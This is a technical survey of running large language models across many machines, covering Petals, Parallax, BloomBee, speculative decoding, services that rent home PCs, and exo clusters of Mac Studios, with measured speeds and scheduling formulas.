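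The client's copy is much smaller than the server's. In a conventional transformer such as BLOOM, the server stores two lists of numbers per token for each layer, so a server with ten layers keeps 20 lists per token, while the client keeps one. For 1,000 tokens, the client has to send about 14 MB. This takes roughly five seconds at 25 megabits per second, the minimum connection speed the developers recommend for clients.

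Borzunov and colleagues compared the three approaches on a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, split across four older gaming cards. They made each transfer between stages fail with a set probability. The figures are in tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | No failures | 0.01% of transfers fail | 0.1% fail | 1% fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cache on servers only, restart after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | did not finish in an hour |
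| No cache | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals, two caches | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

Each text needs 4,096 transfers, so at a failure rate of 0.1% per transfer, fewer than 2% of attempts finish without a failure, which is why restarting becomes impractical so abruptly. When nothing failed, Petals was about 30% slower than the standard method, which the researchers attributed to its less mature software.

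These failure rates are high. At the speeds measured, a rate of 0.01% means a failure about every four minutes, and 0.1% means one every half minute. By comparison, in a chain of 22 home computers that each stay online for eight hours, one would leave about every 22 minutes on average. However, all four cards were in the same machine with no bandwidth limit, so resending the stored inputs took almost no time. The researchers also shut down random servers in the full system, but they checked only that the results stayed correct and did not report the speed. Still, a pause of several seconds every 20 minutes is tolerable if another server already holds the missing layers.

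### Speed for one user

The main tests used BLOOM at 8 bits and Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, at 4 bits. Most ran on machines in one place with artificially limited connections. The last test of BLOOM on Petals used 14 real servers in Europe and North America, which belonged to individuals and university laboratories. The table shows how fast the system generates a single text for one user and how fast it reads 64 existing 128-token texts at once.

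| Model and hardware | Bandwidth and round-trip time | Generating one text (tokens per second) | Reading a batch of 64 (tokens per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, three T4 cards (16 GB) | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 | 155 |
| Llama 2 70B, three T4 cards | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 | 129 |
| BLOOM, three A100 cards (80 GB) | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.71 | 254 |
| BLOOM, three A100 cards | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 | 112 |
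| BLOOM, ten RTX 3090 gaming cards (24 GB) | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.65 | 230 |
| BLOOM, 12 small servers simulated on A100 cards | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 | 180 |
| BLOOM, 12 small simulated servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 | 44 |
| BLOOM, 14 real servers on two continents | 100–1,000 Mbit/s, real delays | 0.83 | 179 |

At 0.83 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes four minutes, and 50,000 tokens take nearly 17 hours. Borzunov and colleagues considered about one token per second enough for many interactive uses. That was reasonable in 2022, but one token per second is far too slow for an agent that works through tens of thousands of tokens.

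Bandwidth hardly affected the speed of generating a single text. On the three A100 cards, cutting bandwidth to a tenth reduced the speed from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second, and then raising the round-trip time to 100 milliseconds reduced it to 1.23. The longer round trips added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with twelve, or 70 to 80 milliseconds per server. Later systems such as BloomBee use speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead, to produce more tokens per round trip.

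The 14 real servers were also better equipped than typical home computers. Their graphics cards ranged from the RTX 3060 to the A5000, a workstation card, and by the usual specifications had about 240 GB of memory in total. That averages 17 GB per server, about twice as much as the most common gaming PC has. Their connections, at 100 megabits per second or more, were also faster than typical household uploads. Four of the servers were behind firewalls and communicated through a relay, which shows that the system can work on ordinary home and office networks.

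### Throughput for many users

The figures in the batch column are much higher because they measure a different task. The tokens in a batch already exist, so each server can process thousands of them in one pass, as in prefill.

Total generation throughput rises when the chain handles several texts at once. With ten users on the ten RTX 3090 cards, each got 1.17 tokens per second instead of 1.65, so the total rose to nearly 12 tokens per second, or about a million a day. With slower connections (100 megabits per second, with 100 milliseconds of latency), each user got 0.34, for a total of 3.4. Borzunov and colleagues report that in an earlier test on the 12 simulated servers, with the same slow connections, eight simultaneous users each lost only about 20% of their speed.

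Large batches also depend on bandwidth much more than single texts do. When ten users shared the RTX 3090 cards and bandwidth fell from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second, batch reading slowed from 131 to 28 tokens per second for each user, while generation slowed only from 1.17 to 1.05.

### The comparison with offloading

Petals' best-known claim is that it is up to ten times faster than offloading, the main way to run a model too large for one's graphics card. Offloading keeps the weights in the computer's main memory or on its disk and copies each layer to the card just before it is needed. For a dense model, it must copy all the weights for every token. A fast connection between main memory and the card carries 32 GB per second, so copying BLOOM's 176 GB takes 5.5 seconds, or 22 seconds from a fast disk. Petals can be faster because it sends only 14 kB of activations between computers,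 even when they are on opposite sides of the world.

Offloading has a theoretical limit of 0.18 tokens per second, assuming an infinitely fast graphics card. Petals was 9.5 times faster than that limit on three A100 cards with a fast network, and 4.6 times faster on the two-continent network. Real offloading software was much slower than the limit, taking about 20 seconds per token on an A100, so Petals on the three A100 cards was 35 times faster than the real software.

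Petals' advantage over offloading shrinks or disappears for batches, because offloading can use each layer for thousands of tokens after loading it. Offloading's theoretical limit for reading a batch was 170 tokens per second, compared with 179 for Petals on the two-continent network and 112 on the A100 cards with slow connections.

The comparison is also less favourable to Petals for today's mixture-of-experts models, because offloading only has to copy the experts that each token uses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each output token, or 8 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Copying that much at 32 GB per second would take a quarter of a second. A single computer with about 300 GB of main memory could therefore produce at most four tokens per second, several times what Petals achieved across two continents. Few home computers have that much memory, but someone with access to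 one might have little reason to use a chain of 20 strangers' PCs.

### Adapting the model without changing it

Petals users can also adapt the model to a particular task. The client keeps a small set of extra parameters, and the servers pass data forward and gradients back through their layers without changing their own weights. Many users can therefore train different sets on the same servers at once. A failed pass is easy to repeat because training needs no key-value cache. Petals was not designed to retrain all of BLOOM's parameters, which would take almost 3 TB of graphics memory with a common optimizer. Pluralis-8B later trained a whole model split by layers.

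### Dishonest servers, private prompts and unpaid volunteers

Petals relies on servers to do the work honestly. A faulty or malicious server can return false activations, and the client can't easily detect them, since checking a layer's output means running the layer. The developers proposed several remedies. In their first paper, servers would deposit points as a pledge and publish a digital fingerprint of each input and output, and anyone who proved a mismatch could claim the pledge. In the second, special participants would send test requests that look like normal ones and ban servers that answer wrongly. A client could also run the same text through two separate chains of servers and compare the results.

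All of these methods require extra computation, and two chains need twice the hardware. Fingerprints are also hard to compare because different graphics cards can round the same calculation slightly differently, so results from honest servers may not match exactly. Random tests would catch a server that cheats often, but could easily miss one that falsifies a few chosen answers.

Privacy is a problem even if every server returns correct results. The first server receives the numbers that the client looked up in the embedding table. This table is public, so the server's owner can match the numbers to tokens and read the prompt. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network. They mention cryptographic methods and privacy-protecting hardware as possible future solutions.

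The system also gave people little reason to contribute. A user can run a client without running a server, so demand can outgrow supply. The developers suggested reward points that volunteers could exchange for faster service, but points would also give cheats a motive to claim work they had not done. The project's instructions, which the software database Ecosyste.ms reproduces, advertised a more modest reward. Volunteers who hosted at least ten layers could have their name shown on the network's status page.

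### Memory for waiting users

Petals chooses layers and routes by rules of thumb. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, December 2025) examines how much better the same hardware could perform. It proves that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and presents a faster approximate method instead.

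The main flaw Sun and colleagues found in Petals is how it divides a server's memory. A server needs room for its layers and for the key-value caches of all the texts in progress. Petals sets aside a fixed amount for caches, however many users there are, and fills the rest with layers. When the cache space runs out, new users have to keep retrying, with waits of up to a minute between attempts. They estimate that an A100 server on a 100-megabit connection has enough computing power and bandwidth for more than 80 short texts at once, but enough memory for only 21.

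Their method starts from the number of texts that the system should handle at the same time:

layers on a server = M / (s + c · R), rounded down

M is the server's usable memory, s the size of one layer, c the size of one text's cache for one layer, and R the target number of simultaneous texts. The method then places layers on the fastest servers first and sends each new text along the route with the lowest estimated total of waiting, network and computing time. In the tests, the new method put 41 of BLOOM's layers on an A100 and three on a small server, while Petals put 53 and four. This may make chains slightly longer, but users spend much less time waiting.

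The researchers tested both methods on BLOOM with nine and with 26 servers, using prompts of 20 tokens. The average time per token fell by 60 to 80%. In one test, clients far from all the servers sent a request for 128 tokens every ten seconds on average. The average fell from 4.76 to 1.43 seconds per token, so a complete answer took about three minutes instead of ten.

Almost all of this gain came from a shorter wait for the first token, which fell from 456 seconds to 63. The time for each later token fell only from 1.21 to 0.94 seconds, and in one of the other tests it rose slightly. The new method therefore helps much more when the network is busy than when one person has it to themselves.

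The largest gain, about 80%, came in a simulated network of 26 servers. Its individual links had delays of about a millisecond or less, far shorter than those between home computers on different continents. All the servers were whole or partitioned A100 cards inside one machine, connected by an emulated network. Sun and colleagues left unreliable servers to future work, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if volunteers kept leaving.

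### Whether the public network still runs

The public network was active in 2023. That September, BigScience's *Releases* announced that the project's chatbot was running Falcon 180B, a newly published model slightly larger than BLOOM, at about two tokens per second. The project's instructions later listed the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, as a model volunteers could host.

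Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. By June 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed no active maintainers for the project. The last numbered release came out in September 2023, and the code last changed in September 2024. The developers have not formally closed the project, and its installation page on the Python software index still directed users to the public network in August 2026. However, there may be too few volunteers online to form a complete chain for any model. The software remains freely available, so private networks could be running without appearing in any public directory.

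## Parallax, BloomBee and speculative decoding: faster generation over slow links

Petals produced less than one token per second for a single user across two continents, partly because every token had to wait for the network at each server. Since 2025, developers have tried to shorten the chain of servers, keep the graphics cards busy while messages travel, and produce several tokens per trip.

### Parallax: planning the whole pool

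Parallax is software for running a model on a pool of unequal graphics cards. It comes mainly from Gradient, a company that builds decentralised AI systems. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLAX*, argue that slow machines and badly placed layers often limit Petals' speed because it doesn't plan for the pool as a whole. Parallax does this planning in two steps.

The first step decides which card holds which layers. It treats each geographical region separately, so a chain need not cross an ocean, and it prefers chains with few stages, because the delay of an extra stage usually outweighs the benefit of sharing the computation. For each possible number of copies of the model, the scheduler searches for the arrangement with the fewest stages. It then gives each number of copies k a score:

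Z(k) = kᵅ / (C + s · r)

C is the computing time for one pass through the model, s is the average number of stages per copy, r is the average delay per stage, and α sets how much weight extra copies get. Suppose a pool has two large cards that can each hold half the model and four small ones that can each hold a quarter. A copy on the large cards has two stages and a copy on the small cards has four, so running both gives an average of three. If C and r are both 50 milliseconds, adding the second copy slows the average pass from 150 to 200 milliseconds, but the pool can serve twice as many texts. The scheduler chooses two copies if α is 1 and one copy if α is 0.25. It then shifts layers towards the faster cards in each chain.

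The second step picks a route for each request. Every second or two, the cards post to a distributed hash table their current computing time per layer and their delay to other cards. The scheduler then finds the fastest path through all the layers in order, if necessary using part of one copy of the model and part of another. Petals' clients also look for the fastest path, so the main new element is the joint plan for placing layers.

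Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 gaming cards in separate data centres, about 10 milliseconds apart on average, though they describe these machines as volunteer nodes. They ran Qwen3-32B, whose 32 billion parameters take 64 GB at 16 bits each. Parallax handled an average of 1.58 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an earlier system with a fixed division of work, and up to 3.6 times as many. Its response times were 1.66 times shorter on average and up to 3.2 times shorter. The researchers did not run Petals for comparison.

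The largest gain in throughput was from 0.11 to 0.40 requests per second. With 8-bit weights, which need fewer cards per copy, the advantage was usually smaller. The response times are hard to interpret. One average is 37.6 milliseconds, about as long as an RTX 5090 would need to read 64 GB of weights once, so it can't be the time for a complete answer. The ratios between response times are probably more reliable than the units they are reported in.

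These tests provide little evidence about performance on home computers on different continents, where delays are longer and machines leave without warning. Tong and colleagues measured how long Parallax takes to make a new plan (under 9 milliseconds for 256 cards), but not how long the pool takes to carry it out, which depends on how long the cards take to download their new layers.

### BloomBee: less waiting for the network

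BloomBee, released in April 2026, extends the Petals software. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The team optimised total throughput because they intended BloomBee for work that can wait, such as processing large document collections. They first measured Petals running a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on three RTX 5090 cards and generating 32 texts at once. Transfers between machines took 18% of the time in a data centre, but 57% when the cards were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

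One remedy is to use fewer machines. BloomBee can move part or all of the key-value cache from the graphics card to the computer's main memory, which frees space on the card for more layers. Its planner can also leave out a machine whose connection is too slow to be worth the extra hop. With the cache in main memory, the 30-billion-parameter model ran on two cards instead of three, which raised throughput by 22% at 20 megabits per second.

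BloomBee also uses micro-batches, so a card can work on 16 of the 32 texts while the activations of the other 16 travel to the next machine. At 20 megabits per second, this alone raised throughput by 39.5%.

Compression makes the messages smaller. Petals rounds activations to 8 bits, while BloomBee compresses them without losing information. Each 16-bit number consists of two bytes. The first holds the sign, the rough size and the leading digits, and often repeats from one number to the next, while the second is close to random. BloomBee stores all the first bytes together so that a compression program can find the repetition more easily. In one sample from a smaller LLaMA model, the data shrank to 46% of its original size. In the speed tests with the 30-billion-parameter model, it shrank only to 75%, from 416 to 313 kB per hop. Compression raised throughput by 18% at 20 megabits per second,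 and by 76% when combined with micro-batches.

With the best combination for that speed, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as many as Petals and 1.46 times as many as Helix, another system for mixed hardware. This is the total for 32 texts, so each text grew by about two tokens per second. Chen and colleagues simulated the slow network by limiting bandwidth inside one cluster, and they don't mention adding delay.

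BloomBee also ran across California, New Jersey and Canada, using one A100 data-centre card and two gaming cards on links of 280 to 643 megabits per second. It reached a total of 108 tokens per second, compared with 89 for Petals and 66 for Helix. Each text was generated at 3.4 tokens per second. The chain had only three machines, whereas Kimi K3's files would fill 65 cards of 24 GB.

### Speculative decoding: several tokens per trip

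Fewer hops and smaller messages make each trip through the chain faster, but ordinary decoding still needs one trip per token. Speculative decoding gets around this by having a small model guess ahead:

1. A small "draft" model, which can run on the user's own computer, writes the next k tokens one after another.
2. The client sends all k tokens through the chain together. The large model processes them in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probabilities for the token at each position.
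3. Starting from the left, the software accepts each drafted token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. Here p is the large model's probability for that token and q the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining drafts and picks a replacement using the large model's probabilities. If it accepts all the drafts, the large model supplies one extra token.

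Each pass therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the large model gives it 0.3, the software accepts it half the time. If it rejects the token, it randomly picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates as more probable than the draft model did, with chances proportional to the difference. This correction gives the output exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because memory speed usually limits decoding.

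If the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

The first 1 is the token the large model always supplies. The second draft counts only if the first was accepted, which gives a², and so on. In *DiP-SD*, Xu, Zhou and Niu (2026) estimated an acceptance rate of 0.78 from 100 prompts, using a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model for Qwen3-32B. With seven drafted tokens, the formula gives (1 − 0.78⁸) / 0.22, or about 3.9 tokens per pass. Three drafted tokens would give about 2.9, and even an unlimited number would give about 4.5, because a long run of guesses almost always contains a mistake. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, seven drafted tokens would give about two tokens per pass.

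The 20-node chain in the earlier example took about one second per token. To check seven draft tokens, each node has to send the activations for eight tokens, which takes 9 milliseconds instead of 1 at 100 megabits per second. If the computing time stays at 10 milliseconds per node and the delay at 40, a pass through the chain takes 1.18 seconds. Xu and colleagues' draft model needs about 34 milliseconds per token on an RTX 3090, so drafting the seven tokens adds 0.24 seconds. The chain then produces 3.9 tokens every 1.42 seconds, or 2.8 tokens per second.

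### When guessing ahead slows things down

Chen and colleagues found that speculative decoding can reduce throughput when many texts share a slow link. Every text in the batch now sends activations for all its candidate tokens, and those that the large model rejects waste bandwidth. Speculation pays only if the bandwidth S of each link meets this condition:

S > B · (N − g) · D / ((g − 1) · d + (g − m) · c − f / n)

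B is the number of texts in the batch, N is the number of tokens sent for each text, g is the average number produced per pass, and D is the size of one token's activations. In the denominator, d is the delay per link and c is the computing time per node. The drafting time is f, the number of nodes is n, and a pass that checks drafts takes m times as much computing as an ordinary one.

With the figures from the 20-node example and m at 1, speculation needs only 3.5 megabits per second to save time on one text, which almost any home connection can provide. A batch of 32 texts needs about 110 megabits per second, nearly twice the typical household upload speed of 60. Shorter delays raise the threshold further because there is less waiting to avoid.

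BloomBee tries to lower the threshold by discarding unlikely candidates after the first machine processes them and before they cross the internet. This removed 60% of the candidates and kept 96% of the acceptance rate. With a batch of 32 texts, speculation then raised throughput by 12.5% on a 45-gigabit network and by 1% at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, speculation reduced throughput from 95 to 75 tokens per second, so BloomBee switches it off on such links. Chen and colleagues tested only batches, and speculation could still speed up a single text on the same connection.

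Some texts finished sooner even when total throughput hardly changed. At 500 megabits per second, half the texts were complete after about 31 seconds, while ordinary decoding took 40 seconds to complete the whole batch. The texts that finished early were those whose next words the draft model could easily guess.

### DSD and the price of a looser check

Song, Chen and colleagues added speculative decoding to Parallax in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (November 2025). Their version, decentralized speculative decoding (DSD), was up to 2.56 times as fast as ordinary decoding on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and up to 2.59 times as fast on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

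The tests used models with 8 billion parameters, each spread over four to eight data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory and 100-gigabit links. Any one card could have held the whole model, so the results show that the method works on a divided model but don't measure its speed over the internet. Song and colleagues expect the largest benefit with three to eight nodes and a link delay three to ten times as long as the computing time. In the fastest test, each pass produced about four tokens, but drafting and checking took time that reduced the gain. On a chain where delay takes up most of the time, the speed-up could be closer to fourfold.

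DSD also relaxes the acceptance rule. It first looks for "key" tokens, such as numbers and function names, by testing whether the two models disagree strongly about a token. Key tokens get the strict check. For all others, DSD replaces the large model's probability P with a blend that includes the draft model's probability Q:

P′ ∝ P¹⁻ᵗ · Qᵗ

The software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The check is strict at t = 0, while at t = 1 the draft model's tokens are in effect checked against its own probabilities. Song and colleagues recommend values of 0.1 to 0.3. With only two possible tokens, if the large model gave the first a probability of 50% and the draft model gave it 70%, DSD at t = 0.2 would treat the large model's probability as 54%.

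This means the output is no longer guaranteed to match the large model's. The text becomes a mixture of the two models' outputs, with more from the small model as the check gets looser. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, with the published percentages converted into numbers of problems. Song and colleagues don't define the setting r, but lower values seem to mean looser checks.

| Method | Problems solved (of 164) | Speed compared with ordinary decoding | Tokens per pass |
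| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary decoding | 140 | 1 | 1 |
| Speculative, apparently strict | 139 | 2.46 | 3.55 |
| Relaxed, r = 0.92 | 141 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Relaxed, r = 0.90 | 139 | 2.56 | 3.86 |
| Relaxed, r = 0.87 | 132 | 2.62 | 3.88 |
| Relaxed, r = 0.82 | 131 | 2.59 | 3.92 |

A difference of one or two problems is noise, so mild relaxation did no visible harm here, but it was only about 4% faster than the apparently strict version. Lowering r from 0.90 to 0.87 added another 2% in speed but solved seven fewer problems. Song and colleagues report up to 15 to 20% extra speed from relaxation, and across five tasks DSD was 11 to 21% faster than Eagle3, an established form of speculative decoding. On HumanEval, though, DSD had most of its advantage over Eagle3 even with the apparently strict check. The extra speed from the relaxed rule doesn't seem worth it for a user who wants the large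 model's answers.

### One user's stream and total throughput

A single user benefits only when the next token of their own text arrives sooner. SaladCloud, which rents out time on home PCs, reported that an RTX 3090 running an 8-billion-parameter model generated 47 tokens per second for one text and a total of 167 for four at once. Each of the four texts therefore slowed to about 42 tokens per second. The table makes the same distinction between total speed and speed per text for the methods above.

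| Method | One user's stream | Total throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer or closer machines in the chain | Faster | Higher |
| More copies of the model | Shorter queues, but no faster once generation starts | Higher |
| Larger batches | Slightly slower | Much higher |
| Micro-batches | No gain, since one text cannot be divided this way | Higher on slow links |
| Compressed activations | Saves about a millisecond per link at 20 megabits per second | Higher on slow links |
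| Speculative decoding | Two to three times as fast if the draft model guesses well | Higher only with enough bandwidth |

The distinction also explains some very large claims. Xu and colleagues simulated a system in which users' devices draft tokens and one central server checks them. Its throughput was up to 17.9 times that of ordinary decoding, but at most 1.93 times that of ordinary decoding that also handles users in batches.

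### What companies do with idle home PCs

Several companies rent people's idle graphics cards and sell the computing power for AI. SaladCloud has more than 60,000 consumer cards active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (September 2026). If each card had only 8 GB of memory, together they would have 480 TB, enough for about 300 copies of Kimi K3's files.

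SaladCloud doesn't combine machines in this way. Each copy of a customer's program runs on a separate machine, and SaladCloud's instructions for running language models on home PCs are written for a single consumer card and models of up to about 14 billion parameters. A 24 GB card can also run compressed models of up to 34 billion, but SaladCloud advises against anything larger. It also hosts models itself and sells access to them, including Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. For work that isn't urgent, it recommends a queue from which each PC takes a job, much as Folding@home volunteers' computers do.

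Accounts differ on how FAR Labs, a start-up in Abu Dhabi, runs models. Tom's Hardware reports that its software splits a model into pieces across several machines. According to FAR Labs' *Single and Multi-Node Inferences*, however, one machine normally handles the whole request, and only the largest models run on several machines, all on the same local network rather than spread across strangers' homes. FAR Labs' *Multi-Machine Setups* adds that these machines need wired gigabit Ethernet because Wi-Fi is unsuitable.

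A separate page on FAR Labs' website does describe splitting a model between homes. Groups of three machines in the same city or with the same internet provider would split models of more than 100 billion parameters between them, over encrypted connections. The page isn't in the contents list of the company's *Whitepaper*, so it may describe an earlier or future plan. It says the machines will work together "without lag" but gives no measurements.

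Evolving Edge, a start-up in Austin, distributes jobs with Ray, a tool that data centres also use. Tom's Hardware reports that Evolving Edge, like FAR Labs, is targeting smaller open models, which leaves little reason to split a model across homes.

The free program *mesh-llm*, which lets people pool their own machines, follows the same rule. It splits a model across machines only when the model is too big for one.

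## exo: large models on several machines in one room

Companies that rent home PCs mostly avoid splitting a model across those PCs, but some people split very large models among a few computers side by side. A well-known program for this is exo, free software from EXO Labs. It began as a way for a few university students to pool whatever devices they had, and its main users are now people who want to run large open models on their own Macs.

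Macs suit this work because the graphics processor shares the computer's main memory. The Mac Studio, a small desktop computer, comes with up to 512 GB of memory, so its graphics processor can use up to 64 times as much as a common 8 GB gaming card has.

### How exo divides a model

Each computer runs its own copy of exo, and the copies find each other on the local network without configuration. According to EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, exo then measures each machine's computing speed, memory size and memory speed, as well as the network between them, and uses the results to plan which machine does what.

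In pipeline mode, each machine holds consecutive layers of the model. EXO Labs' *Transparent Benchmarks* gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on small M4 Pro Macs with 24 GB each. For a single request, one Mac generated 49.3 tokens per second, two generated 44.4 and three generated 39.7, so each extra Mac added two to three milliseconds per token. With several requests at once, two Macs generated a total of 95.7 tokens per second and three generated 108.8.

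Tensor mode splits every layer across the machines, which can generate a single text faster but requires far more exchanges between them. Qwen3 235B, which has 235 billion parameters, has 94 layers and needs two exchanges per layer, or 188 per token. Each message takes about 300 microseconds over an ordinary network connection between Macs, so the exchanges alone would take at least 56 milliseconds per token. One Mac Studio can produce the whole token in 51 milliseconds, so tensor mode doesn't speed up this model unless the message delay is much shorter.

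### Direct memory access over Thunderbolt

Apple shortened the delay in December 2025 with macOS 26.2, which added remote direct memory access (RDMA) over Thunderbolt 5 cables. With RDMA, the Thunderbolt hardware writes incoming data straight into memory that the receiving program has set aside, instead of passing it through the operating system's network software. exo 1.0, released on 18 December 2025, supported RDMA.

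*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) reports that the delay falls from 300 microseconds to under 50, a reduction of at least 83%. EXO Labs advertises a reduction of 99%. At 50 microseconds, the 188 exchanges take about 9 milliseconds per token.

Each Mac still has to hold its own share of the model, and one Mac can't directly read another's memory. Apple's technical note *TN3205* explains that RDMA over Thunderbolt supports only sending and receiving, with programs on both Macs taking part. People often describe the linked Macs as one pool of memory, which is a bit misleading.

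The cables also limit the size of the cluster. exo needs a direct cable between every pair of Macs that use RDMA, so four Macs need six cables. The connection can't automatically route data through a third machine. Apple's example for five Macs connects them in a ring, where the program has to forward the data and each forwarding step adds delay.

### Measured speeds on four Macs

Geerling, a technology blogger, tested exo on four Mac Studios lent by Apple. Two had 512 GB of memory and cost $11,699 each, and two had 256 GB and cost $8,099 each. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. The table shows speeds in tokens per second, as reported in AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost from new RDMA*. The table also includes llama.cpp, another free program, which puts different layers of the model on each machine and did not support RDMA.

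| Model and software | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B, exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters), exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters), exo | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

With exo, four Macs ran Qwen3 1.6 times as fast as one, about half the 3.2 times that EXO Labs gives as the most a user can expect from four machines. The time per token fell from 51 to 31 milliseconds, but a perfect four-way split would have cut it to 13. The other 18 milliseconds went to communication between the machines and to work that doesn't shrink as machines are added.

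EXO Labs labels the DeepSeek test as 8-bit, but 671 GB of weights would not fit on one Mac, so the single-Mac figure presumably comes from a more compressed version.

A second tester, Weinbach, ran Kimi K2 Thinking on the same combination of Macs at about 25 tokens per second with RDMA, compared with 5 over a standard connection (*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, 2025). The first token took about two seconds to appear, and the cluster drew less than 450 watts. Weinbach did not consider the cluster worth buying for one person, since paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper. Weinbach also estimated that a server built around Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips would have at least 50 times the throughput.

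Newer Macs have raised the speed somewhat. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has over 800 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, according to Voorhees's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (2026). Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that four Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra chip generate over 36 tokens per second with this model in tensor mode. Apple used MLX, its own machine-learning software, which exo also relies on. The company is now developing an app, currently called Harbor, that would turn several Macs into a private AI server, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'Harbor' app will make running local AI across multiple Macs trivial* (2026).

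### Faults and visible signs

Even with four identical computers on one desk, exo was not always reliable. Geerling used a pre-release version and was glad to have a tool that could restart the whole cluster quickly. A team at a medical university in Romania connected four Mac Studios by Thunderbolt alone, and some of them intermittently failed to discover each other. UMFT's *Project Report* (2026) describes how the team solved this by adding Ethernet for discovery and coordination, while Thunderbolt carried the model's data. Pipeline mode was then stable with all three models they tried, but tensor mode was stable only with the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters.

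Some faults were in exo itself. EXO Labs' *EXO v1.0.63 Release Notes* describe a fix for a problem that made machines drop out of the cluster by mistake. The later *EXO v1.0.71 Release Notes*, also from EXO Labs, describe a fix for a bug in the step that adds up the machines' partial results. The bug had corrupted the model's output.

The owner of a Mac would see several signs of exo. The app asks for permission to change system settings and install a network profile, and its dashboard shows the cluster. RDMA is off by default, and to turn it on, somebody has to shut the Mac down, hold the power button and enter a command in recovery mode.

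### One machine for the prompt, another for the answer

In October 2025 EXO Labs split the work differently, giving prefill to Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, and decoding to a Mac Studio. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, and the Spark performs about 100 trillion operations per second, compared with the Mac's 26 trillion. Decoding depends mainly on memory speed, and the Mac's memory is three times as fast, at 819 GB per second compared with 273.

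EXO Labs gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt of 8,192 tokens and had it generate 32 more.

| Set-up | Prefill | Generation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX Spark alone | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| Mac Studio alone | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Spark for prefill, Mac for decoding | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. The answer in this test was short, and a longer one would reduce the pair's lead over the Mac, because the Spark speeds up only prompt processing. At the same speeds, a 1,000-token answer would take 28 seconds with both machines and 32 with the Mac alone.

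The Mac needs the key-value cache that the Spark has built. exo sends each layer's part of the cache while the Spark is still computing, so the transfer costs no extra time if the prompt is long enough. EXO Labs' rule for this is

s > (P / B) · q / K

where s is the length of the prompt in tokens, P the Spark's speed in operations per second, B the bandwidth in bits per second and q the number of bits per stored value. K depends on the model's design and ranges from 2 to 16 in EXO Labs' examples. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an 8-bit cache, the threshold is 5,000 tokens over the 10-gigabit Ethernet cable that EXO Labs used. Over a household upload of 60 megabits per second it would be more than 800,000 tokens, far more than that model can read. Shorter prompts would leave the Mac waiting for the cache, so this method depends on a fast local link.

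People who download exo can't currently reproduce the demonstration. The Spark runs a form of Linux, and on Linux the public version of exo uses only the CPU, according to an article on longform.social.

### Intel laptops and the cost of a network trip

Mac Studios are unusually powerful. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, 2026) describes work on recent Intel laptops with 32 GB of memory, connected by Wi-Fi, which are closer to the machines in an ordinary office. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam wrote their own pipeline software and split an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stored at 4 bits, between two of the laptops.

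The two laptops took 61 milliseconds per token: 42 for computing, 13 for software overhead and 6 for the network trip. The researchers had first measured the network's share at 70%, but they had mistakenly included the time spent waiting for the other laptop to compute. For a single user, one laptop alone generated 24.5 tokens per second, compared with 16.3 for the pair.

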